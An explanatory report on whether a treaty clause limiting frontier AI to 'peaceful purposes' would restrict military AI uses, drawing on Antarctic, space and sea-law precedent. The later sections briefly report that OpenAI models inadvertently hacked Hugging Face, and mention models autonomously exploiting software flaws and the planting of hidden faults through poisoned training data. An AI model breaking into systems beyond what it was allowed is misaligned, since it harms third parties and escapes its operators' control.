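# Whether a peaceful-purposes clause could constrain military uses of frontier AI

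## What a peaceful-purposes clause is and how armed forces use frontier AI

A peaceful-purposes clause is a term in a treaty or contract that limits a place, technology or project to peaceful use. States have agreed to such clauses for Antarctica, the Moon and the oceans. As of mid-2025, they had no global agreement on military AI, only overlapping non-binding frameworks, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center white paper by a Harvard study group.

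If states promised to use frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, only for peaceful purposes, the effect on their armed forces would depend on what "peaceful" means. Under one interpretation, they would have to stop nearly everything they now do with these models, perhaps even paperwork, while under another the promise would rule out almost nothing that international law does not already forbid. Serious governments have supported both interpretations, and the United States has held each at different times.

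### The treaty texts

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. Article I, in the text the United Nations published as *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), begins, "Antarctica shall be used for peaceful purposes only." It then bans "any measures of a military nature", including setting up military bases and fortifications, carrying out manoeuvres and testing weapons of any type. The words "inter alia" and "such as" introduce these examples, so the list is not exhaustive. A second paragraph allows military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose. The ban therefore depends on the activity rather than on who carries it out, so an air force crew may fly supplies to a research station.

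The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 follows the Antarctic model, but only for the Moon and other celestial bodies. In Article IV, states undertake to keep nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, off celestial bodies and out of space generally (United Nations, 2002). They also promise to use the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". The article forbids military bases, installations, fortifications, weapons tests and manoeuvres there but, like the Antarctic Treaty, lets military personnel take part in research. The treaty has no operative peaceful-purposes clause for the space between celestial bodies, where satellites fly, although the preamble includes the phrase in its statement of aims. Article IV also lacks the Antarctic wording about "any measures of a military nature", so states can argue over whether it forbids military activities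 it doesn't list.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea uses the phrase "peaceful purposes" repeatedly but never defines it. Article 88 reads in full, "The high seas shall be reserved for peaceful purposes" (United Nations, 2015). Article 141, in the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, known as the Area, "open to use exclusively for peaceful purposes by all States". Neither article lists prohibited activities, such as military bases or manoeuvres. The closest the convention comes to a definition is Article 301, headed "Peaceful uses of the seas", in the United Nations' *General Provisions*. In it, states promise to avoid "any threat or use of force" that is aimed at another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or that otherwise conflicts with the principles of international law in the UN Charter. Lawyers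 disagree about whether Article 301 settles the meaning of "peaceful" for the whole convention.

### Two readings of "peaceful"

"Peaceful" can be read as non-military, which rules out all military activity, including defensive activity. It can also be read as non-aggressive, which rules out only the unlawful threat or use of force and so allows naval exercises and satellite photography of missile silos.

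"Peaceful purposes" was first read as meaning non-military. *Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation* (Persoz, 2023) traces the phrase through UN records on space and finds that every active participant in the early disarmament talks, including the United States and the Soviet Union, used "peaceful" in this sense. President Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet premier in January 1958 that both countries were using outer space to test missiles and that the time had come to stop. By 1964 ten delegations had asked for a binding rule covering all of space. One of them, Egypt (then the United Arab Republic), spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, which added another 47 states. Some developing states later took the same position on the sea. *Peaceful Purposes Reservation in the Law of the Sea Convention* (Marcos and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2023) reports that Ecuador told the conference drafting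 the convention that reserving the ocean for peaceful purposes had to mean complete demilitarization.

By then the United States had changed its position. Its first successful Corona spy satellite flew in 1960, and a ban on all military uses of space would have denied it satellite reconnaissance and early warning of a nuclear attack. In December 1962 the US representative, Albert Gore, told a UN committee that peaceful purposes were "non-aggressive and beneficial" ones. He added that there was "no workable dividing-line between military and non-military uses" of space, and that any activity should be judged by whether it was consistent with the UN Charter and other international law. American delegates repeated the position in 1965. Persoz records that Hungary called this meaning "improper" and that India regretted it. France had described Article IV as a prohibition of militarization, but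 it adopted the American view when it signed the Moon Agreement, a later treaty that few states have joined. France declared on signing that the agreement's article on peaceful use only reaffirmed the Charter's ban on force.

Supporters of the non-military reading can cite the activities that the Antarctic and space treaties list as banned. These include fortifications, which can be wholly defensive, and manoeuvres, which attack nobody when held on an empty ice sheet. Drafters who meant to ban only aggression would hardly have listed them, and would not have needed to add that soldiers may help with research. Persoz adds that Article III of the Outer Space Treaty already applies the UN Charter, with its ban on force, to all of space. If "peaceful" only repeated that ban, the superpowers had little reason to refuse when other delegations asked them to extend the peaceful-purposes duty from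 celestial bodies to the space around them. Their refusal suggests they thought the word would restrict them further.

The non-aggressive reading has its best textual support in the law of the sea. The heading of Article 301 refers to peaceful "uses" where Article 88 refers to peaceful "purposes", but in the equally authentic French and Spanish versions the heading refers to use of the sea for peaceful purposes. The drafting history also supports this reading. Ten states, most of them developing countries, tried to clarify Article 88 by adding a paragraph about the threat or use of force. The conference rejected that addition to Article 88, but then adopted its content as Article 301, which applies to all sea areas. Marcos and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho find this argument compelling, and the naval powers and most scholars accept it.

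The equivalent argument for space is that states that wrote specific bans into Article IV seem to have left other military uses open. Kilibarda concedes this in *Space law revisited (1/3)*, a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, despite looking for a more pacifist interpretation of space law. Kilibarda also points out that a complete ban on military uses of space might cover the satellites that guide weapons on Earth, and that precise guidance can reduce civilian deaths.

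Neither reading sets a clear boundary. Bangladesh, Brazil, India and Pakistan maintain that foreign navies need a coastal state's consent to hold exercises in its exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles wide where that state controls the resources. Some states defend such restrictions by calling the exercises non-peaceful, but Brazil bases its case on Article 301, the same text that naval powers cite to argue that exercises are allowed. Adopting the non-aggressive reading therefore replaces a dispute over the word "peaceful" with one over what counts as a threat of force.

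Scholars disagree about how contested the peaceful-use norm is. *Peaceful Purposes* contains three short accounts by Cesari, Blount and Salmeri for the International Institute of Space Law. Blount calls the norm one of the most contested in space law, while Salmeri writes of "universal agreement" that Article IV outlaws all military activity on celestial bodies, including defensive activity. Salmeri's claim seems too strong, because the French declaration concerned celestial bodies. Persoz also shows that American space policy since the 1980s has not distinguished those bodies from the space around them, and has defined "peaceful" to allow national security activities. States probably agree only on the activities that Article IV forbids by name. This is an awkward precedent for anyone drafting a new clause, because it suggests that specific prohibitions will hold their meaning better than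 the general word "peaceful", which will be reinterpreted to suit whoever has the capability.

### How one model can serve a hospital and an army

A frontier model begins as a program with a vast set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds the program text, computer code and images, has it predict missing or following pieces, and corrects the weights slightly after each error. This takes many thousands of AI chips running for weeks or months. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the processing time on them. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through long problems and operate other software. The result is a set of files that contains no list of permitted customers. Nor can anyone simply remove the model's military knowledge, because it overlaps so heavily with the knowledge used to answer civilian questions.

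Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. It also needs chips, though far fewer for any one user than training did. The simplest way for a customer to adapt the model to a particular job is to give it a page of written instructions. The customer can also connect it to a searchable archive, give it access to other programs, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of the work. All of these cost far less than building a frontier model from scratch.

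A hospital and an army can use AI models with identical weights. The hospital could use its copy to summarize patient records and flag conflicting prescriptions, while the army could use its copy to summarize intercepted messages and flag reports that place the same battalion in different towns. Comparing the model files would not reveal which use was military. One would have to look at the documents going in, who was asking, and what happened afterwards.

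The purpose of older AI systems was easier to identify because developers built each one for a single task, such as recognising objects in photographs or predicting a price. The Belfer Center dates the shift to general-purpose models to 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's models, and it notes that customers can adapt such models to military ends. In one of its examples, researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations. DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, did not have to build a military product for them to do this.

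A developer's control over how its model is used depends heavily on who holds the weights. A developer that keeps them on its own computers and sells access over a network can, in principle, see requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It loses most of that control once it publishes the weights or installs a copy on a defence ministry's closed servers.

### What armed forces use the models for

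The best documented military use of AI in 2026, by number of people, is office work. In July 2025, the Pentagon brought in Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help it develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Much of the everyday use since then has run through GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) put the number of users at 1.5 million in June 2026, and such reports are typical of the work. Two weeks later the number was almost 1.7 million, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).

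The platform then grew beyond Google's Gemini. At the end of August, after months of security testing, the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the wider rollout of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Three million people have access, but the number who regularly use the tools may be much smaller. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* describes the military version of ChatGPT as a day-to-day assistant, so an accountant at a naval base could use it for the same tasks as an accountant at a bank.

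Intelligence analysis is closer to the fighting. Analysts have more satellite images, intercepts and reports than they can read, and software that sorts and combines them saves hours. The Belfer Center describes how Ukraine used MetaConstellation, a data tool from the American company Palantir, to merge commercial satellite imagery with classified intelligence during the liberation of Kherson. It gave commanders current Russian positions, which they used to direct long-range strikes, so the analysis was part of the targeting process.

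Logistics has the longest history. In the early 1990s, American forces were already using an AI program to plan the movement of people and supplies. Current systems also forecast which equipment will need maintenance. War-gaming is a newer use. It suits language models well because much of the work in a war game is writing scenarios, rules and the messages that players receive. The Belfer Center expects models to reduce the number of analysts a game needs and to find strategies that the players had not considered.

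Cyber defence uses an AI capability that civilian programmers pay for every day. A model that can read a large body of code, find a flaw and draft the repair can do so for an air force network as well as for an airline's. Attackers also need the ability to find flaws.

Public concern tends to focus on targeting support, where the evidence about frontier models is weakest. The best-known examples are Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used to pick out targets from satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage. The Belfer Center discusses them among the consequences of general-purpose models, but it does not establish that either system uses a frontier model, and its description would fit purpose-built data-processing systems equally well. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to find objects of interest in surveillance data, began in 2017 with neural networks trained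 specifically to recognise images. A clause confined to frontier AI might not cover systems like these, even when their use has lethal results.

Armed forces are developing drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft, swarms that share data, and munitions that circle an area and may one day reprioritise their own targets. A drone has to carry its computer or keep a reliable link to one, which favours small, fast, specialised programs. Frontier models seem more likely to contribute during development, by writing control software or helping to simulate a design, and this work leaves no visible trace on the finished weapon.

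Global military spending on AI doubled from an estimated $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and is expected to reach $38.8 billion by 2028, according to figures the Belfer Center cites. These figures cover all military AI, not just frontier AI.

### A clause on a place and a clause on a technology

Most of the older clauses govern a place, which helps establish what they cover and where to inspect. The Antarctic Treaty applies south of 60° South latitude, including ice shelves (Article VI), so a base's location shows whether the treaty covers it. Article VII lets the parties that take part in the treaty's meetings send observers, who have complete freedom of access to every part of Antarctica at any time. They can inspect stations, equipment, and any ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading there. Parties must also give notice of their expeditions and stations, and of any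 soldiers or military equipment they intend to bring. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty provides a weaker version for the Moon, where visits are reciprocal and require reasonable advance notice.

The Antarctic Treaty's peaceful-purposes clause covers the area south of 60° South, but frontier AI isn't confined to an area. The same servers can answer a radiologist and a targeting officer within the same second. Weights can also be copied without removing the original, so an inspector who finds a model in a hospital can't tell from that who else is running it. The Law of the Sea Convention does apply a peaceful-purposes clause to an activity, requiring states to conduct marine scientific research exclusively for peaceful purposes. Marcos and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho think this is probably the least important of the convention's peaceful-purposes clauses, because other articles already restrict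 military activity in the waters where the research takes place.

A promise about a place is also easier to keep than one about a technology. A state that gave up manoeuvres in Antarctica could still hold them at home, and few armies are likely to have had urgent plans there. If "peaceful" means "non-military", a clause on frontier AI would apply wherever the armed forces use it, including in headquarters, depots and pay offices.

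Timing also mattered. When the superpowers negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, nobody had landed on the Moon and neither side knew who would get there first. Persoz attributes the fact that both drafts reserved the Moon for peaceful purposes to this uncertainty. But American spy satellites were already in orbit, and no binding peaceful-purposes duty ever took hold there. Military AI in 2026 looks more like orbit in 1966 than like the Moon, since the Pentagon already has well over a million AI users.

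A last difficulty is whether a peaceful-purposes clause also covers what people make with the thing it regulates. In Cesari and colleagues, Salmeri asks whether minerals mined on the Moon remain subject to the peaceful-purposes duty once removed. Read literally, Article IV covers celestial bodies, and extracted minerals are not celestial bodies. Salmeri thinks the treaty's purpose requires the duty to cover them anyway, since otherwise a state could mine the Moon peacefully and build weapons from what it extracted. The same question arises for frontier AI because developers routinely train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, and engineers install model-written code in machines that never connect to the model again. A clause that limits only the "use" of a frontier model leaves unclear whether it covers a missile running such code.

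## Sorting military uses of AI under the two readings

The same frontier model may serve a hospital and an army, so a peaceful-purposes clause for AI has to sort uses rather than models. The older treaties offer little guidance on how to do this beyond short lists of banned activities, such as bases and weapons tests, none of which resembles summarising a report or scheduling a lorry.

### Four questions about a use

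Four facts are enough to reach a verdict on most uses:

1. The user, meaning the organisation that instructs the model and any other organisation for which it is doing the work.
2. The task, in terms that would make sense to a civilian customer, such as a summary, a timetable or a list of software errors.
3. The operation that the output serves, such as a naval exercise, an invasion or an earthquake response.
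4. The distance from force, meaning the number of human decisions that still separate the output from someone firing a weapon or doing similar damage.

An air force officer might ask a model to schedule fuel deliveries. The user is military, but a supermarket chain does the same task every night. The deliveries could support a training exercise or the start of a war, and the officer may not know which. Several people would still have to give orders before the fuel contributed to an attack.

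Under the non-military reading, whether a use of AI is allowed depends almost entirely on the user and the operation, while under the non-aggressive reading the user is irrelevant and the operation is decisive. The non-aggressive reading is also hard to apply without considering how directly the AI contributes to the operation, though this is not an explicit criterion in either reading. Everything an invading army does, including payroll, serves the invasion in some way, so someone has to decide how indirect a contribution can be and still count as unlawful.

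Space lawyers have faced a similar problem. Freeland (2016), in *Peaceful Purposes? Governing the Military Uses of Outer Space*, distinguishes using satellite information to plan fighting on Earth from the newer practice of using satellites to direct it. The two uses differ in how directly satellites contribute to the fighting, and that contribution has become more direct as the technology has improved.

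### Six uses of one model

Suppose a state has promised to use frontier AI "exclusively for peaceful purposes", without defining the phrase, and its armed forces use one commercial model for six jobs. In the table, an "unlawful attack" means one that violates the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

| Use | Decisions between output and force | Non-military reading | Non-aggressive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
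| Summarising intercepted messages | Many in peacetime, few in battle | Breach | No breach, unless the summaries serve an unlawful attack |
| Planning supply movements | Several | Breach, unless the supplies are for research, relief or another civilian purpose | No breach, unless the supplies are for an unlawful attack |
| Repairing flaws in military networks | Many | Breach, on a strict view | No breach in nearly every case |
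| Finding flaws in an adversary's network | One or two, if the flaw permits an attack | Breach | No breach while the operator only searches; open to dispute after that |
| Ranking targets for human approval | One | Breach | No breach in lawful self-defence; breach in an unlawful attack |
| Designing a weapon component | Many, over years | Breach, if the part is for a weapon | No breach, because no operation exists yet |

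An army that summarises intercepted messages is gathering military intelligence. The non-military reading excludes this even when the army only wants warning of an attack. Under the non-aggressive reading, interception is espionage, which may break the other state's laws but isn't a use of force. How directly this analysis leads to the use of force depends on the pace of the fighting. A weekly summary for a defence minister is many decisions away from any shot, whereas at Kherson similar analysis gave Ukrainian commanders positions to strike.

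Under the non-military reading, whether supply planning is allowed depends on the cargo. Scheduling an air force flight to take stores to an Antarctic research station would be allowed, but scheduling an ammunition delivery would not, even if the ammunition never left the country. The non-aggressive reading allows both until the supplies are on their way to an unlawful attack. The planner could then be in breach days before anyone fires, if somebody can show what the supplies were for.

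The non-military reading looks least attractive when applied to network repair. A patch injures nobody, and insecure military networks endanger everyone if they control missiles. Yet the reading excludes defensive activity, including protecting an air force's communications. A supporter might reply that maintenance, like mending a barracks roof, is not a "measure of a military nature". But the Antarctic Treaty bans the barracks itself, and the same argument would soon exempt the army's payroll and transport software too. The non-aggressive reading would allow routine repairs. Even when the network is being used for an unlawful attack, such a repair contributes little to it.

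Finding flaws in someone else's network takes the same skill. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. The non-military reading clearly bars military use of this ability. The non-aggressive reading probably permits searching for flaws, since a search does no damage and a flaw that a state keeps secret can hardly threaten an adversary who doesn't know about it. That reading is harder to apply when the operator plants code that could shut down a power station, because governments disagree about when a cyber operation amounts to a use of force.

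Of the six uses, target ranking is the closest to force, with only one decision remaining. The non-military reading clearly prohibits it. Under the non-aggressive reading, a state that is lawfully defending itself may rank targets with any model, but an aggressor may not, even though their screens would look identical. Human approval changes neither verdict, because the word "peaceful" has no obvious bearing on how much of an attack a machine carries out. This differs from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which human control is a central issue.

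A weapon component may be designed years before it is used. Under the non-military reading, the design work is military from the start if the part fits only a weapon. A fin for a glide bomb is an easy case, and a battery that would also suit a delivery drone is a hard one. Under the non-aggressive reading, there is no operation to judge yet, and international law generally lets states arm themselves, so the design is allowed by default. A government could spend a decade using frontier AI to prepare a war of conquest and breach the clause only when it threatened or began the war. A weapon that another treaty bans might be an exception, but only if "peaceful" also requires obeying international law beyond the rules against aggression.

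### One finding that serves defence and attack

Neither reading draws its line between repairing one's own network and searching for flaws in someone else's. A discovery that two AI companies disclosed in December 2026 suggests that such a line would be hard to draw.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time without a secret key, and a weakness means the problem is easier than people had thought. According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The remedy is to switch to newer standards that use different mathematics.

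The companies did not name any algorithms or disclose their methods. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither they nor the US government has revealed whether the discovery weakens the affected standards or breaks them completely. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that a British official did confirm the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in current use.

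The defensive use came first, at least in public. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, urged operators of national security systems to switch to the newer standards faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the advice, which includes making an inventory of public-key algorithms and deciding what to do about equipment that nobody can patch. Otto connects the advice with papers on another kind of cryptography that Anthropic had published that week. However, the joint statement says the weaknesses are unrelated to those papers and confirms that the government's announcement referred to the unpublished discoveries.

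Until a system has switched, the knowledge its defenders need could also help anyone who wants to read its traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the federal deadline is 2030, so an attacker could have years to use that knowledge. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause it. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. Johnson, however, takes the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

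Whether the finding counts as peaceful depends on who receives it and what they do with it. The researchers' original work would be peaceful under both readings, because a private company was testing a model and no military operation was involved. A bank that used the finding to replace its algorithms would also satisfy both readings, but a navy that did the same would breach the non-military reading. An intelligence agency that used the finding to read a foreign army's messages would be in the same position as the army with its intercepts. None of these recipients has to run the model, so a clause on the "use" of frontier AI would not cover them unless it also covered knowledge that a model had helped to produce months earlier.

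The companies' report to the government is also awkward to classify, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department. The NSA (2026) lists both codemaking and codebreaking among the subjects of its work. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. On a strict non-military reading, responsible disclosure gave the output of frontier AI research to a military user. A state that took such a clause seriously would first need a civilian agency able to do the NSA's defensive work.

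### Whether the user settles the matter

One could summarize the verdicts so far by saying that they depend on who the user is under the non-military reading, on whether the operation is lawful under the non-aggressive reading, and on what the model does under neither. The claim about the user is the weakest part of this rule.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, define military AI systems as those that national military institutions develop, operate or use, which is close to a pure user test. They were setting the scope of a field of arms control research, not interpreting the word "peaceful", but a drafter could easily borrow the definition.

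Under a test based on who the user is, an army would wrongly be found in breach for using a frontier model to plan water deliveries after an earthquake. The Antarctic Treaty would allow this work because it lets soldiers and military equipment be used for any peaceful purpose. The version of the non-military reading with the best textual support therefore depends on what the soldiers are doing, and it permits relief work. The non-aggressive reading also permits it, as long as the state where the earthquake struck has agreed to let the army in. There is still some reason for suspicion, because the army keeps the software and the experience, and both will be useful in its next campaign.

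The user test errs in the other direction with a civilian intelligence agency. The agency belongs to no armed force, so a government could escape the clause by moving its military analysts there. A test based on activity would classify each summary by its reader. It would count summaries of a battalion's messages for the general staff as military, but not summaries of a trade delegation's messages for the finance ministry, however objectionable they may be. Real agencies are harder to classify. VandeHei describes tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors working in the compound that houses the NSA, and a single report could have authors from all three groups.

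Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors, which are private companies, have built AI command software that assigns tasks to drones and have partnered with AI companies to develop military applications of frontier models. Read literally, their definition covers such a system once the army operates it, but not while the contractor's engineers are still designing it, because no military institution is yet developing, operating or using it. A test based on activity would cover the design work from the start but not the company's civilian work, so a manufacturer of fighters and airliners could use the model on the airliners. Someone would then have to sort the work contract by contract, and parts common to both aircraft would raise the same problem as the battery.

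When an army buys a civilian product, the only change may be who uses it. If the clause governs only use, each use is judged separately, and the purchase doesn't make the original training military. If the clause also governs development, the drafter has to decide whether to judge developers by what they intended or by what they could foresee. A foreseeability test would cover almost every frontier model now in training, since any developer can see that the Pentagon buys such models. It seems fairer to treat adapting a model for the military, such as by fine-tuning it on military data or packaging it for soldiers, as a new act, because that work has its own user and purpose.

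### Lawful operations and dangerous tasks

The rule is nearly right about the non-aggressive reading, but "lawful" can refer either to the decision to use force, which the UN Charter governs, or to the way an army fights, which the laws of war govern. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) cites an argument that the AI targeting systems Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data in ways that could breach its obligations under the laws of war. A state could commit such breaches during a war of self-defence that the Charter permits. If "peaceful" excludes only aggression, AI target ranking that breached the laws of war in such a conflict would still comply with the clause. It would fail under Gore's 1962 formula, which also required compliance with the rest of international law. A drafter who adopts the non-aggressive reading has to choose between these two standards.

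What the model does hardly matters under either reading. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Breaking into a network is a very hostile task, but the incident involved no military user or operation, so it would not be a breach under either reading. The task matters only when it has no civilian version, as with designing a warhead, which is military work even when a university does it and no matter who asked for it.

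Some researchers want regulation to start from the system's behaviour instead. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose extra oversight for a class they call AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems. A system belongs to the class if it meets two conditions:

- It depends on machine-learning methods, such as neural networks, that bring risks particular to AI. It might misidentify targets, for example, or perform badly in terrain unlike its training data.
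- At least one capability that depends on those methods contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some autonomy, whether or not a human oversees it.

The second condition covers command software as well as weapons. The examples include the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its targets, and Defense Llama, a system for command, targeting and report writing from the American company Scale AI. A system doesn't need a frontier model to be included, and Israel's Lavender is also among the examples. Simmons-Edler and colleagues do stress that the gap between civilian and military applications is unusually small for modern AI, so armies can easily repurpose civilian advances.

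Of the six uses, only target ranking clearly meets both conditions. Summaries of intercepts would also meet them once they informed strikes. Supply planning and network repair normally would not, nor would weapon design, because the finished component may contain no AI. The class therefore excludes most of the Pentagon's current AI use but includes targeting in both lawful and unlawful wars, so it matches neither reading of "peaceful". It better addresses the danger of a machine mistaking a civilian for a soldier. A state that cares most about that danger should probably write a rule about it instead of relying on the word "peaceful".

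### Commercial models in surveillance and targeting

The four questions apply once somebody gives the model a task. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the military problem begins earlier, in the training data. They focus on intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), which they think policy debate has neglected in its preoccupation with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

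Developers train commercial models partly on personal information, which they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. Companies gathered much of it to sell advertising, but details of where people go and whom they know are also useful for finding and watching them. Training leaves traces of this information in the weights, and outsiders can extract some of it by querying the model. Techniques for making a model "unlearn" particular data don't reliably help, because comparing the model before and after can expose the data the developer wanted to remove. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that commercial models already connect consumer data with surveillance and target lists, and that both the developer's own government and a foreign adversary can exploit the connection.

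Khlaaf and colleagues' account of the mechanism is more convincing than their evidence of military use. Microsoft proposed that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield. Primer Technologies advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources, and Scale AI presented an "AI ammo-factory" to US Special Operations Command. These sales efforts don't establish that anyone used a commercial model to choose a target. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that the systems they do link to deaths, including Lavender and Gospel, aren't general-purpose models.

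If the mechanism is real, neither reading covers it. A company that trains a chatbot on people's social media posts is a civilian user with a commercial aim, and there is no military operation to judge. The clause would apply only when an intelligence officer began asking the finished model about those people, and by then their information would be in every copy of the weights.

### Separate models for armed forces

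Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that states may need to insulate military AI from commercial models, mainly for security reasons. Nobody can trace all the data and human labour behind a commercial model, so an adversary could plant a hidden fault by tampering with web pages or with the ratings people give during training. They cite the US Navy's chief information officer, who advised against commercial models for operational use. They concede that purpose-built military models would still make errors and leak training data to anyone who could observe their outputs.

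Separation would make the non-military reading easier to apply. If armed forces could use only models built for them, an outsider could identify the user from the model, and commercial developers could presume that their remaining customers were civilian. But that reading permits a military model hardly any function beyond research and relief, so a promise not to build one would have much the same effect. Separation would achieve almost nothing for the non-aggressive reading, because an army would run its lawful and unlawful operations on the same military model, and someone would still have to find out what each output was for.

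It is also unclear what would count as a separate model. An army that fine-tunes a copy of a commercial model has its own file, but the contents are mostly the same. Khlaaf and colleagues themselves leave open whether anyone can develop a military model without building on commercial sources, and an army that tried would need its own frontier-scale supply of chips, data and engineers. The Pentagon has instead adopted versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

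Most of the edge cases would also remain. A contractor would have accounts on both kinds of model and engineers who used both. An army sent to help after an earthquake would have to use either a military model for civilian work or a commercial model it had promised not to use. A company that found a cryptographic weakness with a commercial model could still describe it to a navy in a short memo.

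## Testing whether an undefined clause would add any obligation

Suppose a treaty contained the sentence "Each party shall use frontier AI for peaceful purposes", with no definition, list or annex. The sentence would be legally binding, but it might only repeat duties the parties already have under other treaties. It would add an obligation only if it forbade or required something that their existing commitments do not. That depends first on which reading of "peaceful" would prevail.

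### Interpreting the bare promise

Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contain the rules for interpreting treaties. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. However, the International Court of Justice applies both articles as customary law, which also binds states that are not parties to the convention.

Article 31 starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, which slightly favours the non-military reading, since people who talk about peaceful nuclear energy mean power stations, not warheads kept for self-defence. But "peaceful" can also mean "non-violent", which would allow military uses such as running an army's payroll. The undefined clause also lacks the word "exclusively", which the Outer Space Treaty includes. A lawyer could argue that the state had promised to have some peaceful uses without giving up the others, although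 that is hard to reconcile with the good faith that Article 31 also requires.

The interpreter then considers the context, which includes the rest of the treaty, its preamble and any agreement all the parties made when concluding it. In the Antarctic Treaty, the context largely settles what "peaceful" means, because the banned activities include defensive ones. The bare promise has no such list, but a state could try to supply context by attaching a declaration, as France did when it signed the Moon Agreement. Under Article 31, a declaration counts as context only if the other parties accept it as related to the treaty.

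The treaty's object and purpose could support either reading. If governments wrote it to stop an arms race, the non-military reading would serve that aim better. If they wrote it to share research on preventing accidents, the purpose would be little help in deciding whether the clause rules out military use.

Article 31 also requires interpreters to consider the parties' later practice, but only where it establishes their agreement about the meaning. In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling in the Antarctic, the Court refused to treat resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as such an agreement, because Japan had not supported them. American practice alone therefore couldn't settle what "peaceful" means in an AI treaty. But it might if the other parties stayed silent, since the UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that silence can amount to acceptance when circumstances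 call for a reaction. States that favoured the non-military reading would have to keep protesting, or the clause could come to be read more loosely, as older ones have.

Finally, Article 31 requires interpreters to consider other rules of international law that apply between the parties. These include the UN Charter, whose right of self-defence favours the non-aggressive reading.

All this would probably leave the meaning ambiguous. Article 32 then lets the interpreter consult the drafting history and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. The closest recent negotiation on a digital technology took place in a UN working group on cyber-security that finished in July 2025. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes a dispute over whether the group's final report should promote the use of information technology for "exclusively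 peaceful purposes". China, Iran, Pakistan, Indonesia and Cuba wanted strong language of this kind. China pointed out that the principle had long been part of the group's consensus, and supporters feared that weakening it might seem to legitimise force in cyberspace. The United States, Italy, El Salvador and Brazil replied that states were already using these tools in conflicts, and that the report should stress that such use must comply with international law. The final version dropped "exclusively" and added a reference to use consistent with international law.

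The working group's report is not a treaty and would only be background to an AI clause, but both sides could use it. Supporters of the non-aggressive reading could show that states softened the phrase once military use was common. Their opponents could reply that diplomats don't work to remove a word that has no effect, so the American side must have thought "exclusively peaceful" demanded more than obedience to existing law. Persoz makes the same argument about the Outer Space Treaty.

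### Military use at the time of signing

Under Article 32, interpreters can consider what armies were doing before a treaty was signed as one of the circumstances of its conclusion, although it doesn't count as later practice. In 2026 those circumstances include the Pentagon's everyday use of commercial models, and they may also include wartime targeting. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 strike targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If the report is right, it is much more direct evidence of a frontier model being used in targeting than anything known about Lavender or Gospel.

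Under the non-military reading, a state with armed forces like these would breach the treaty on the day it came into force. An interpreter would hesitate to conclude that its government meant to promise so much in one sentence, with no transition period. The Chemical Weapons Convention did bind states that still held stockpiles, but it gave them ten years to destroy the weapons and set rules for doing so. Article 32 also allows an interpreter to consult these circumstances when the ordinary meaning leads to a "manifestly absurd or unreasonable" result, and instant breach by several major powers might qualify.

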